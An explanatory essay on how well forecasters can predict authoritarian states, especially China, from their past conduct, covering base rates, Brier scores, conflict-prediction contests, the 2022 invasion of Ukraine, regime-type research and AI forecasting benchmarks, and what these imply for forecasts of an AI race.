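# Predicting Authoritarian States from Their Past Conduct, and What It Means for Forecasts of an AI Race

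## What does it mean to predict a government from its past?

To judge whether a government will invade a neighbour or break a treaty, forecasters look at what it did in the past, or at what other governments did in its position. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on precedent. Many of them describe an AI race, in which states compete to reach more capable AI first and each speeds up because of the others. Predicting how such a race would go requires guessing what the governments in it will do. When a government is authoritarian and shares little about its plans, its past conduct is often most of the evidence a forecaster has.

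In the more dramatic forecasts, states race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Diplomats have recently used the term more broadly. In September 2026 the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), it said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's State Council wrote "AI" in its own account of the agreement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted alongside the American one. In these announcements "super intelligence" covers AI of any kind, so a promise to discuss it doesn't commit either country to anything about superintelligence in the technical sense.

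### Which governments

An authoritarian government, or autocracy, is one whose citizens do not choose their rulers through fair and reasonably competitive elections. In a personalist regime, one leader controls appointments and policy with little check from the party or army. In a party-based regime, a ruling party controls appointments and policy and can sometimes restrain the leader.

*How Dictatorships Work*, by the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz, defines a regime as the basic rules, written or unwritten, by which a country picks its leaders and policies. One regime can outlast many leaders, as Communist Party rule in China has. A country can also stay autocratic while one regime replaces another. Iran had a monarchy until 1979 and has had clerical rule since, and the two have made very different choices at home and abroad. So when a forecaster says that "the same government"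 has done something before, we should ask what has stayed the same. The Chinese governments of 1950 and 2026 belong to one regime, but they have different leaders and the country has changed greatly.

China is the main case because it is the authoritarian state best placed to contend for the lead in AI. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes it as a rival to the United States in AI publications, patents and venture capital. The essay also says that China's economy is by some measures as large as America's, whereas the Soviet economy never reached half the size of America's. Russia matters here mainly for its record on war and arms control. The Gulf monarchies have cheap energy and land for data centres but fill them with American chips. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that the United Arab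 Emirates' two flagship AI computing companies can buy those chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027.

### Three inferences

A forecaster can use the past to predict a government's behavior in three ways. She can expect the government to repeat what it did in a familiar situation, use its record to predict how it will act in a situation it has never faced, or look at what other governments did in a similar situation. Each method needs different evidence, and they can give different answers to the same question.

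Chip sales are a good example. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a powerful chip two product generations behind its latest. Early in 2026 Chinese officials told customs agents to keep the H200 out and told technology firms to buy it only when absolutely necessary, according to Reuters' sources, cited in HotHardware's *China Allegedly Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*.

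By July the officials had softened their position. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply for a limited number of chips, and that the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still putting self-sufficiency first. In November about 600,000 H200s, three times the reported ceiling, were sitting in Hong Kong. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, but that the government had not yet approved imports in large numbers.

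If Washington offered Chinese firms Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US export controls still bar, would the Chinese government let the firms buy them in bulk?

If this is one more offer of American chips, the forecast is that the government will refuse it or, at most, allow a small number of imports. It has had almost a year of chances to let in the H200 and has let in only a few.

But a Blackwell offer may be a new situation. Chinese chips cannot yet match even the H200 in some respects, and the government made some concessions in July when its firms ran short of computing power for training. Perhaps it would concede more for a chip it cannot hope to replace soon, but it might equally be more afraid of depending on one. The record supports both readings, so a forecaster who treats the situation as new should move much closer to even odds.

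The conduct of other governments in a similar situation suggests that the answer is yes. The Emirates have accepted the access Washington offered. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company has just expanded its Nvidia deal, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

The Gulf comparison is the weakest of these, and it is easy to see why. Gulf funds have mostly invested in partnerships with foreign technology firms, and have not tried to compete head-on with the American and Chinese giants. The Chinese government has a domestic chip industry to protect. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, went through Chinese state media and policy commentary on the H200 and found four arguments for refusing it:

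- Washington could cut off supply again, as it did without warning in April 2025 with the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.
- Imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers that need them.
- Foreign chips might contain hidden means of surveillance or shutdown (Nvidia denies this).
- Developers would grow more dependent on Nvidia's software.

Little of this affects a Gulf monarchy in the same way, so for prediction, "an autocracy to which Washington offers chips" covers at least two situations.

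Observers have made the same mistake about China on a much larger scale. For years many argued that authoritarian governments could not foster innovation, because autocrats restrict the flow of information and let officials plunder research budgets. As a Chatham House essay recounts, China's leaders adapted by opening parts of the economy and investing in scientists while keeping political control, and in 2025 the country entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index. Such an index is a loose measure, and the essay argues for its author's own theory of "smart authoritarianism". Still, anyone who had predicted China's technology from the record of typical autocracies would have been badly wrong.

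The H200 story is also hard to verify. CNA's account relies on unnamed sources, and the two Chinese agencies it approached did not respond. Geddes and colleagues warn that dictatorships often make decisions in secret and in informal settings, and that they may publish deliberately inaccurate information. A forecaster can see that chips are piling up in Hong Kong, but she has to infer whether the government is protecting its chipmakers, bargaining with Washington or undecided. Each possibility implies a different prediction about Blackwell.

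### Counting cases and keeping score

When forecasters look beyond a single government, they need to choose a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the current one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. For example, *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. When an autocratic leader lost power, the regime fell with him only about 45 percent of the time, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

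The choice of reference class can affect a forecast more than the counting of cases within it. During the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, the political scientist Lucan Way suggested using the collapse of communism in 1989–91 as a guide to what would follow. Geddes and colleagues preferred to use nearly all transitions since the Second World War, arguing that the communist cases were few and unusual. Their data gave a gloomier outlook for the Middle East, partly because countries under personalist rulers such as Libya's Muammar Gaddafi were less likely to become democracies after the regime broke down. Neither choice is simply correct, because a broader class provides more examples but they may have less in common with the case being predicted. For most decisions about advanced AI, even a broad class contains few examples.

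Forecasters can also check themselves using calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events occur. If she gives 80 percent to each of a hundred events, about eighty should happen. The Brier score is the squared gap between her probability and the outcome, averaged over all her forecasts, so lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example, if she puts a probability of 0.8 on the Chinese government still withholding bulk approval for the H200 in six months, that forecast scores 0.04 if approval is still withheld and 0.64 if it is not.

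- If it does, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

The penalty for a wrong forecast at that level of confidence is sixteen times the penalty for a right one. A forecaster who always gives 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

A forecaster can get a low score without knowing anything about the governments in question. In the same data set, monarchies fell at a rate of about 2 percent a year. Someone who says each January that every monarchy is certain to survive the year will score 0 in about 98 cases out of 100 and 1 in the other two, for an average of 0.02. The same forecast would be wrong far more often for military regimes, which fell at about 13 percent a year. A forecast that things will go on as they are is called a persistence baseline, and an expert shows skill only by beating it. That is hard because so much does go on as it is, but the baseline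 misses every onset, the start of something new such as a war or a reversal of policy.

### What a race forecast has to predict

Most of the decisions that would shape an AI race are onsets. There are at least seven of them, and only a few have a direct precedent, in which the same government has already faced much the same choice.

- **Will the government centralise development**, by pulling the work of competing companies into one state project? There is no direct precedent with leading AI companies, at least in public. Forecasters borrow from other technologies. When Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, imagined a US government takeover of AI, they compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and to the Apollo Program. To apply those cases to China is to change both the technology and the government.

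- **Will it buy or refuse foreign chips?** Here the precedent is direct and recent. Even so, the H200 record shows a government that refused, relented a little and then stalled, all within a year.

- **Will it steal models?** The precedent is partial. Chinese state hackers have a long record of taking industrial and military secrets. Copying the weights of a leading AI model, the numbers that make up the trained system, would be a further step, and there is no well-established public case of a state doing it. That absence is weak evidence, since a successful thief has every reason to keep quiet.

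- **Will it slow down?** No direct precedent exists for a government that holds back its most advanced AI because it fears the technology. By keeping H200s out, the Chinese government has accepted slower training for the sake of self-reliance. It has shown that it will give up some speed for something it values, which leaves open whether it values safety as much.

- **Will it sabotage a rival?** There is no public case of one great power attacking another's AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010 and that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, comes close in purpose. In March 2026 strikes on two Amazon facilities in the Emirates damaged part of the company's cloud service there, as EnterpriseAM reported. That happened during a war, and it is some way from a peacetime attack meant to hold back a rival's AI.

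- **Will it sign an agreement?** China and the United States have now done so, on modest terms. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported would meet by November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. In November, by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of this limits how capable a system either country may build, so it is poor evidence that either would sign something that did.

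- **Will it keep the agreement?** There is no direct precedent yet. The September commitments are too new, and talking to each other costs both sides very little. The promise about military decisions asks for more, but it would need verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a human officer made a decision or merely approved what a machine proposed.

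## How accurate are forecasts of what states will do?

Forecasters predict what states will do over the next few months fairly well, largely because states tend to keep doing what they are already doing. Forecasts several years ahead are much less accurate, and forecasters are worst at predicting when states will start something new. This is a problem for forecasts of an AI race, which look years ahead and depend mostly on such changes.

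### Experts, volunteers, analysts and officials

The best-known evidence is discouraging. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He typically asked them to divide probability among three outcomes: no change, change in one direction, and change in the other. The experts beat undergraduates but lost to the better statistical models, and they were overconfident. According to Mandel and Barnes's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, and experience made no difference.

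Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, had better results. It won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services. Over two years, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events, and those who forecast well at first generally continued to do so. The project called its most accurate forecasters "superforecasters". The rest were still somewhat overconfident. When participants gave an outcome a 95 percent chance, it happened about 85 percent of the time.

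Mandel and Barnes studied professionals at work. They took 1,514 forecasts from the internal reports of 15 Canadian intelligence analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had put a number on each forecast, and outside experts then checked what happened. In 94 percent of cases the analysts were on the right side of even odds, and their average Brier score was 0.074. That score breaks down into three parts:

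Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The variance is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall. The analysts' discrimination, or how well they separated the events that happened from those that did not, lowered that score by about three-quarters. The calibration error was small and came mostly from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes showed that the analysts would have done better with more extreme probabilities, for example by changing every 75 percent forecast to 90 percent.

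They also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the wording was too vague to tell clearly whether the event had happened. Including these with partial scores raised the average only to 0.090.

Most intelligence reports give no numerical probabilities, which makes their accuracy much harder to score. Two researchers, Stastny and Lehner, had readers estimate the probabilities that reports implied, then compared those estimates with a prediction market run inside the US intelligence community. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a reply to their study, pointed out that the readers' estimates closely followed their own opinions. The comparison may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy as much as that of the reports.

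The largest study of officials found severe overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were about the future. When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

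Their average Brier score was 0.280, so a typical official would have done better by answering "50 percent" to everything, which scores 0.250. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. They were also too ready to believe whatever they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them whether the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the two average probabilities added up to 110 percent instead of 100.

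Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence lowered the average score from 0.291 to 0.274. Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution.

### Why the results differ

Analysts in Ottawa were underconfident when they wrote 90 percent, but officials in Friedman's survey who said 90 percent should have said something closer to 60. Both findings can be true because the two groups had different tasks. The officials gave quick answers on a wide range of subjects. The analysts wrote about regions they knew, chose which forecasts to make, and had managers and colleagues who questioned their drafts.

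Accuracy also depends on how far ahead a forecast looks. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) notes that the experts in the earlier book did worst on long-range questions, which often looked five years or more ahead. Of the Canadian forecasts, 59 percent looked less than six months ahead and 96 percent less than a year. Over similar periods, the best teams in the IARPA tournament scored about as well as the Canadians.

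The questions may also have been easier. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which is almost perfect. Tetlock and Mellers argue that nobody knows how to compare question difficulty across studies, especially when the experts rating it already know the answers. The Canadian researchers' larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, disputes that easy topics explain the result. It covered 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and found that the analysts were just as accurate on the key judgments of their reports.

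That reply does not settle how many of the forecasts amounted to "nothing will change". The variance of 0.240 implies that either about 40 or about 60 percent of the forecast events happened, so they were not rare. But analysts can word a forecast of no change as an event that will happen or as one that won't. One analyst wrote that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. Another wrote that distrust would almost certainly stop two parties from forming a stronger alliance. If both were right, the first forecast would count as an event that didn't happen and the second as one that did, although both predicted no change. The analysts easily beat a forecaster who knew only the overall frequency of events, but Mandel and Barnes did not test them against a persistence baseline, which would have been much harder to beat.

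A forecast that China will put its AI companies under one state project by 2030 resembles Tetlock's early questions more than the Canadian ones. It concerns events years away, the forecaster often has a strong theory about the Chinese government, and nobody will hold her to account for a long time. So we should expect accuracy closer to that of Tetlock's experts.

### A model of political bargaining

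The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has claimed far better results for a model that hardly uses past conduct. Specialists on a country list every person or group with a stake in a decision. For each one, they estimate three numbers: the position of the preferred outcome on a scale, the amount of influence, and the importance placed on the decision. The model then calculates which people or groups would gain by pressing others to move, adjusts positions accordingly, and repeats the process until the positions settle. The forecast is the outcome at which they settle.

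In 1984 the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita used his forecasting model to predict who would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, naming Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani. Five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani president. Stanley Feder, who used an early version of the model at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reported that it was right about 90 percent of the time. He added that the analysts' ordinary forecasts were usually right too, and that the model's main advantage was precision.

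Outsiders have had trouble checking the 90 percent figure. Many of the forecasts were for government or business clients, who did not publish them, and Bueno de Mesquita kept the program's code private. Scholz, Calbert and Smith had to reconstruct the model from his published descriptions to examine it. In a 2009 review of one of Bueno de Mesquita's books, Tetlock called for open tests against other forecasters.

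*The European Union Decides* (2006), by Thomson, Stokman and colleagues, reports the nearest thing to an open test. They interviewed specialists about what each EU government wanted from dozens of proposed laws and ran competing models on the answers. A simple weighted average of the governments' positions did about as well as any other model, and better than one built on Bueno de Mesquita's approach. This suggests that much of the accuracy may come from the specialists' knowledge of what each government wants, which outsiders lack for China's leadership.

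The model also predicts less than race forecasters usually want to know. It predicts the outcome of bargaining that is already under way, and is less useful for predicting whether a government will suddenly raise a new issue.

### Forecasting war against "no change"

Researchers who forecast armed conflict test their forecasts against persistence, the assumption that current levels of violence will continue. VIEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System run by Swedish and Norwegian researchers, held a competition to predict how monthly deaths from fighting in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. During those months, war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region and killed more than 1,300 people in a single month.

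*The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) reached fairly hopeful conclusions. Models that used the timing and location of past violence did particularly well, and a combination of all the entries beat the average entry. But sophisticated models still failed to predict changes.

Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most of the models in the same contest did worse, on common measures, than a forecast of no change. On a measure that also penalizes getting the direction of change wrong, the no-change forecast beat every model that made country-level forecasts.

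It is hard to beat because peace is so common. VIEWS has a record for each country in each month, and 87 percent of those records show no deaths from the kinds of fighting it tracks. When researchers instead divide the map into squares about 55 kilometres wide, the figure is 99 percent.

For their next contest, the organisers asked for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. An average can hide the risk that matters most, a small chance of many deaths. A 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 percent chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths.

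Some baselines are harder to beat than "no change". *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes one, nicknamed "conflictology", which takes the death tolls in a map square over 12 recent months and treats each as an equally likely outcome. This is close to a pure test of predicting from past conduct. It works well where fighting is already going on, but it assigns zero probability to war where those 12 months were peaceful.

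### Why most alarms are false

Even a good model will raise mostly false alarms about rare events. Suppose that one country in a hundred starts a war in a given year, and that a model is right 90 percent of the time, both for countries that start one and for countries that don't. Take 10,000 cases:

- 100 countries start a war. The model raises the alarm for 90 of them and misses 10.
- 9,900 countries do not. The model correctly stays quiet for 8,910 and raises a false alarm for 990.

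That makes 1,080 alarms, of which 90, or about 8 percent, are true, so a government that acted on every alarm would be responding to a false one eleven times out of twelve.

The alarm is still useful, since it raises the estimated chance of war from 1 percent to 8 percent. But for half of the alarms to be correct, the model would have to be right about 99 percent of the time on countries that stay at peace. Always predicting peace would be right 99 percent of the time overall, compared with 90 percent for the model.

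The model's warnings barely improve a forecaster's Brier score, on which lower is better. A forecaster who gives a probability of 8.3 percent when the model raises an alarm and 0.1 percent when it doesn't will score about 0.0092 on average. One who always says 1 percent will score 0.0099. The Brier score also counts a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad. No government does, and Tetlock and Mellers note that an analyst whose only error was about World War III should not expect much praise.

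A forecaster can do much better by combining different kinds of evidence. If each added signal is as reliable as the first and the signals' errors are unrelated, two alarms raise the probability to 45 percent and three raise it to 88 percent. In practice the errors are often related, because troop movements, angry speeches and diplomatic ultimatums all also appear when a government is bluffing.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

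Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a good test because many people had made forecasts and they disagreed. Russia's past conduct supported both sides. It had invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, but in the spring of 2021 it had massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine and then pulled many of them back.

The American and British intelligence services correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine. In early November 2021 the CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow to warn the Russian government against an invasion. On 3 December the *Washington Post* reported a US assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in the new year. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack.

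Other governments saw the same troops and doubted that Russia would invade. In late January 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that Western warnings were causing panic in Ukraine. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, later told *Le Monde* that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would take a monstrous toll on Russia and that Russia had other options.

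Academic experts were split on whether Russia would attack Ukraine. The Russia specialists Michael Kofman and Michael Kimmage warned in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2021 that Moscow might well go to war. That winter, the Teaching, Research and International Policy project surveyed American scholars of international relations, and only a little over half expected Russia to use force against Ukraine in the coming year.

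Forecasters on public prediction platforms also raised their probabilities of an invasion as February went on. They had satellite photographs, Russia's public demands and whatever Washington chose to disclose. The increase therefore partly reflected the American forecast, and we shouldn't count it as a separate success.

The Americans had better evidence. According to the *Washington Post*'s later reconstruction, they had satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources, and had learned about Russia's war plans by the autumn. The French relied more on what a sensible government would do. They were right that the war would be ruinous, but wrongly assumed that Putin expected the same. In this case, direct evidence of preparations was a better guide than reasoning about his interests.

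American officials then got the next forecast wrong, expecting Kyiv to fall within days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told Congress in March 2022 that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. Intercepts could reveal what Russia was planning, but not how well the plan would work or how hard Ukrainians would resist.

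One correct forecast does not show that a service is well calibrated either. A forecaster who gave this invasion only a 5 percent chance could still have a better average score than the service over a decade in which most feared invasions never happened.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have improved quickly and now forecast about as well as strong human forecasters on some public tests, though these tests cover much more than geopolitics. In an earlier comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

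In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of the best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means a tie, the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win could have been luck. But individually, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03.

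These questions had not been settled when the bots answered them, so the bots could not have known the answers. Some papers have claimed that AI beats superforecasters on questions that had already been settled, but *AI forecasting in 2026* doubts those claims because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

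Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that the human forecasts all dated from 2024, so AI models were being compared with a human baseline that had not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and plans to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

For its market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, which is itself a crowd's forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying that price. None clearly beat the price after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

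ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering "50 percent" scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 71. These models lacked the research tools that the leading systems use, so the leading systems may depend on the price much less.

Neither test's headline result shows how well AI predicts governments in particular. Metaculus asked about everything from Tesla deliveries to elections, and ForecastBench mixes data on armed conflict with share prices and Wikipedia statistics. Metaculus also instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions, but it makes a bot slower to predict the start of something new.

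## Are authoritarian governments harder to predict than democracies?

Authoritarian governments are harder to predict in some ways. They are more likely than democracies to change their foreign policy when a new leader brings new backers to power, and outsiders see less of how they make decisions. Between these changes of leadership, their policy can be very steady. They also differ so much from one another that knowing only that a government is authoritarian is a weak basis for a forecast.

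The argument that authoritarian governments are steadier starts with how long their leaders stay in office. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and in that time the American presidency has changed hands three times. China's government has published five-year plans since the 1950s, and voters can't replace it halfway through one. It also has few veto players, the political scientist George Tsebelis's term for people or bodies that must agree before a policy can change. No opposition party or independent court can block a plan.

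But the same lack of veto players makes a plan easy to abandon. Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy is most stable where many people can block a change. A leader with few checks may also act on false information, because subordinates hide bad news. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China quickly, officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes. It took grain from villages based on that figure, which it later cut to about 200 million, and famine followed.

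### Which dictatorships start conflicts

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted dictatorships by whether insiders could hold the leader to account and whether those insiders were civilians or military officers. She then looked at which governments started militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force against another state) between 1946 and 1999.

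Civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but military juntas and personalist regimes started more disputes. Weeks argues that civilian insiders are wary of war and can punish a leader who blunders into one, whereas officers are more willing to use force. Personalist leaders have no insiders able to punish them, and they tend to be unusually willing to use violence.

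One objection is that juntas may fight more often because of their neighbours rather than their form of government. Countries with hostile neighbours are more likely to end up under military rule, and they would probably fight more often whoever governed them.

A belligerent government can still be predictable. Suppose, for illustration, that one kind of regime starts a dispute with a given rival in 2 years out of 100, and another kind in 4. The second starts disputes twice as often, but "no dispute this year" is the best guess for both. That guess would be right 98 percent of the time for the first and 96 percent for the second.

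A forecaster studying China first has to decide what kind of regime it now is. After Mao's death, senior party leaders shared power and could restrain the top leader. Xi's government abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and he began a third term as party leader in 2022. If his colleagues can no longer restrain him, China's record from the 1980s to 2012 is partly that of a different kind of regime.

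### When the leader changes

Alexis de Tocqueville worried that democracies were ill-suited to foreign policy because their leaders and public opinion changed so often. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, tested this using leadership changes around the world between 1918 and 2018. For each change, they checked whether the new leader relied on different social groups for support than the old one, and whether the country's alliances, trade, sanctions and votes at the United Nations then shifted.

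Democracies were steadier than autocracies on alliances, sanctions and UN votes, even when a new leader had different supporters. Trade was the exception, since a change of supporters made a policy shift more likely in both democracies and autocracies. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds attributes the general pattern to democracies' rules for choosing leaders and making policy, which give new leaders less reason and less freedom to change policy.

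Two studies of UN votes support this. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll 2015) linked shifts in voting to changes in which groups supported the leader. *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly* (Smith 2016) found that realignment was especially likely when the leader of an autocracy with a small circle of supporters lost power. Such countries tended to drift back towards a neutral position between agreeing and disagreeing with the United States, so a forecaster may also be able to guess the direction of the shift. But a UN vote has few direct consequences for a government, so these results may not apply to decisions about war or weapons.

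All of this research is about what happens when leaders change, which is rare in many autocracies. Suppose a democracy changes leaders every 5 years and reverses a policy after 1 change in 10, while a dictatorship changes leaders every 20 years and reverses the policy after 4 changes in 10. Both reverse it about once every 50 years, so the average chance of a reversal in any given year is about the same. But a reversal is four times as likely after a dictator is replaced as after a democratic handover.

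These numbers are also invented, but they show how critics of Tocqueville and admirers of China's long-term planning can both be partly right. Xi was born in 1953 and has not publicly named a successor. A forecast for 2040 has to account for the succession, which a forecast for next year can mostly ignore.

Findings about the average democracy may also not apply to the United States. Leeds mentions Brexit and President Trump's first-term changes to foreign policy as possible exceptions to her findings. After Washington's reversals over Nvidia chip sales, a Chinese analyst could reasonably argue that the United States is harder to predict than China.

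### What reaches the leader

A government with the same leader and the same aims can still surprise observers if the leader misjudges the situation. Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, argues that such misjudgments depend on how information flows between the leader and the agencies that handle diplomacy, defence and intelligence.

Jost calls institutions integrated when the agencies advise the leader together and can challenge one another's claims. In siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader separately, so none checks the others' claims. In fragmented institutions, the leader largely shuts the agencies out, and officials have little reason to gather information he will not use.

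China has had all three. In 1962 its leaders feared that the Nationalists, who had fled to Taiwan after losing the civil war, were about to invade the mainland. Mao still allowed broad discussion then, and the scare passed without a war. By 1969 he had cut himself off from much of the bureaucracy during the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against supposed enemies within the party and state. Chinese troops clashed with Soviet forces on the border that year. According to Jost's *Bureaucracies at War*, Chinese diplomats privately doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe, but the institutions of the time did not convey these doubts to Mao effectively.

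The problem continued after Mao. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025), a review of Jost's book, describes it in China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam and in the 2001 crisis, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane and China held the crew for eleven days. Both times, Chinese leaders were too confident about what the other side intended and how it would respond, and agencies had no process for testing one another's assumptions.

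These cases complicate many scholars' fear that China will blunder more as collective leadership gives way to Xi's personal power. In the lecture *Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in Chinese Foreign Policy*, Jost (2021) argued that China's past miscalculations came from leaders' relations with their advisers rather than from a lack of political accountability. Weeks puts more weight on whether insiders can punish the leader. The two arguments are partly about different things, since Weeks studied who starts disputes and Jost studied whether leaders got what they wanted from crises. Still, Weeks's argument suggests watching whether anyone could remove Xi, while Jost's suggests watching whether Xi's diplomats and generals ever argue in front of him.

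Jost also tested his theory on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Leaders with integrated institutions achieved their aims in crises more often, and institutional design predicted performance better than regime type did. Democracies can also have poorly integrated institutions. Before India's war with China in 1962, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru sidelined his defence advisers. US President Lyndon Johnson made many decisions about Vietnam at informal Tuesday lunches instead of in the National Security Council.

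Leaders accept poor information because officials who know a great deal and talk to each other are better placed to embarrass or remove them. Mastro suggests that if a secretive leader keeps his agencies apart, outsiders could infer that he is probably afraid of them.

But she doubts that better institutions would prevent as many mistakes as Jost implies. Officials often lack the crucial facts themselves, and leaders tend to fit even accurate reports to what they already believe. A leader's distrust could also cause both the bad institutions and the bad decisions, since a leader who distrusts his own officials may be equally suspicious of foreign governments.

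A misinformed government is hard to predict because forecasters can no longer infer its actions from its interests. French intelligence misjudged Russia for this reason before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

### Why breaks come as a surprise

Sometimes the missing information isn't recorded anywhere. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly support something they privately dislike because honesty is dangerous. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used the idea to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who brought it about. He cites a survey taken a few months afterwards, in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

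His explanation relies on thresholds. Each person will join a protest once enough others have joined. Imagine ten citizens who need the following numbers of people to be protesting before they take part:

- **Society A:** 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9
- **Society B:** 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

In society A, one person protests alone, because everyone else will join only if at least two people are already protesting. In society B, the second citizen is slightly braver and joins the first. The third citizen then joins them, and so on until all ten are protesting.

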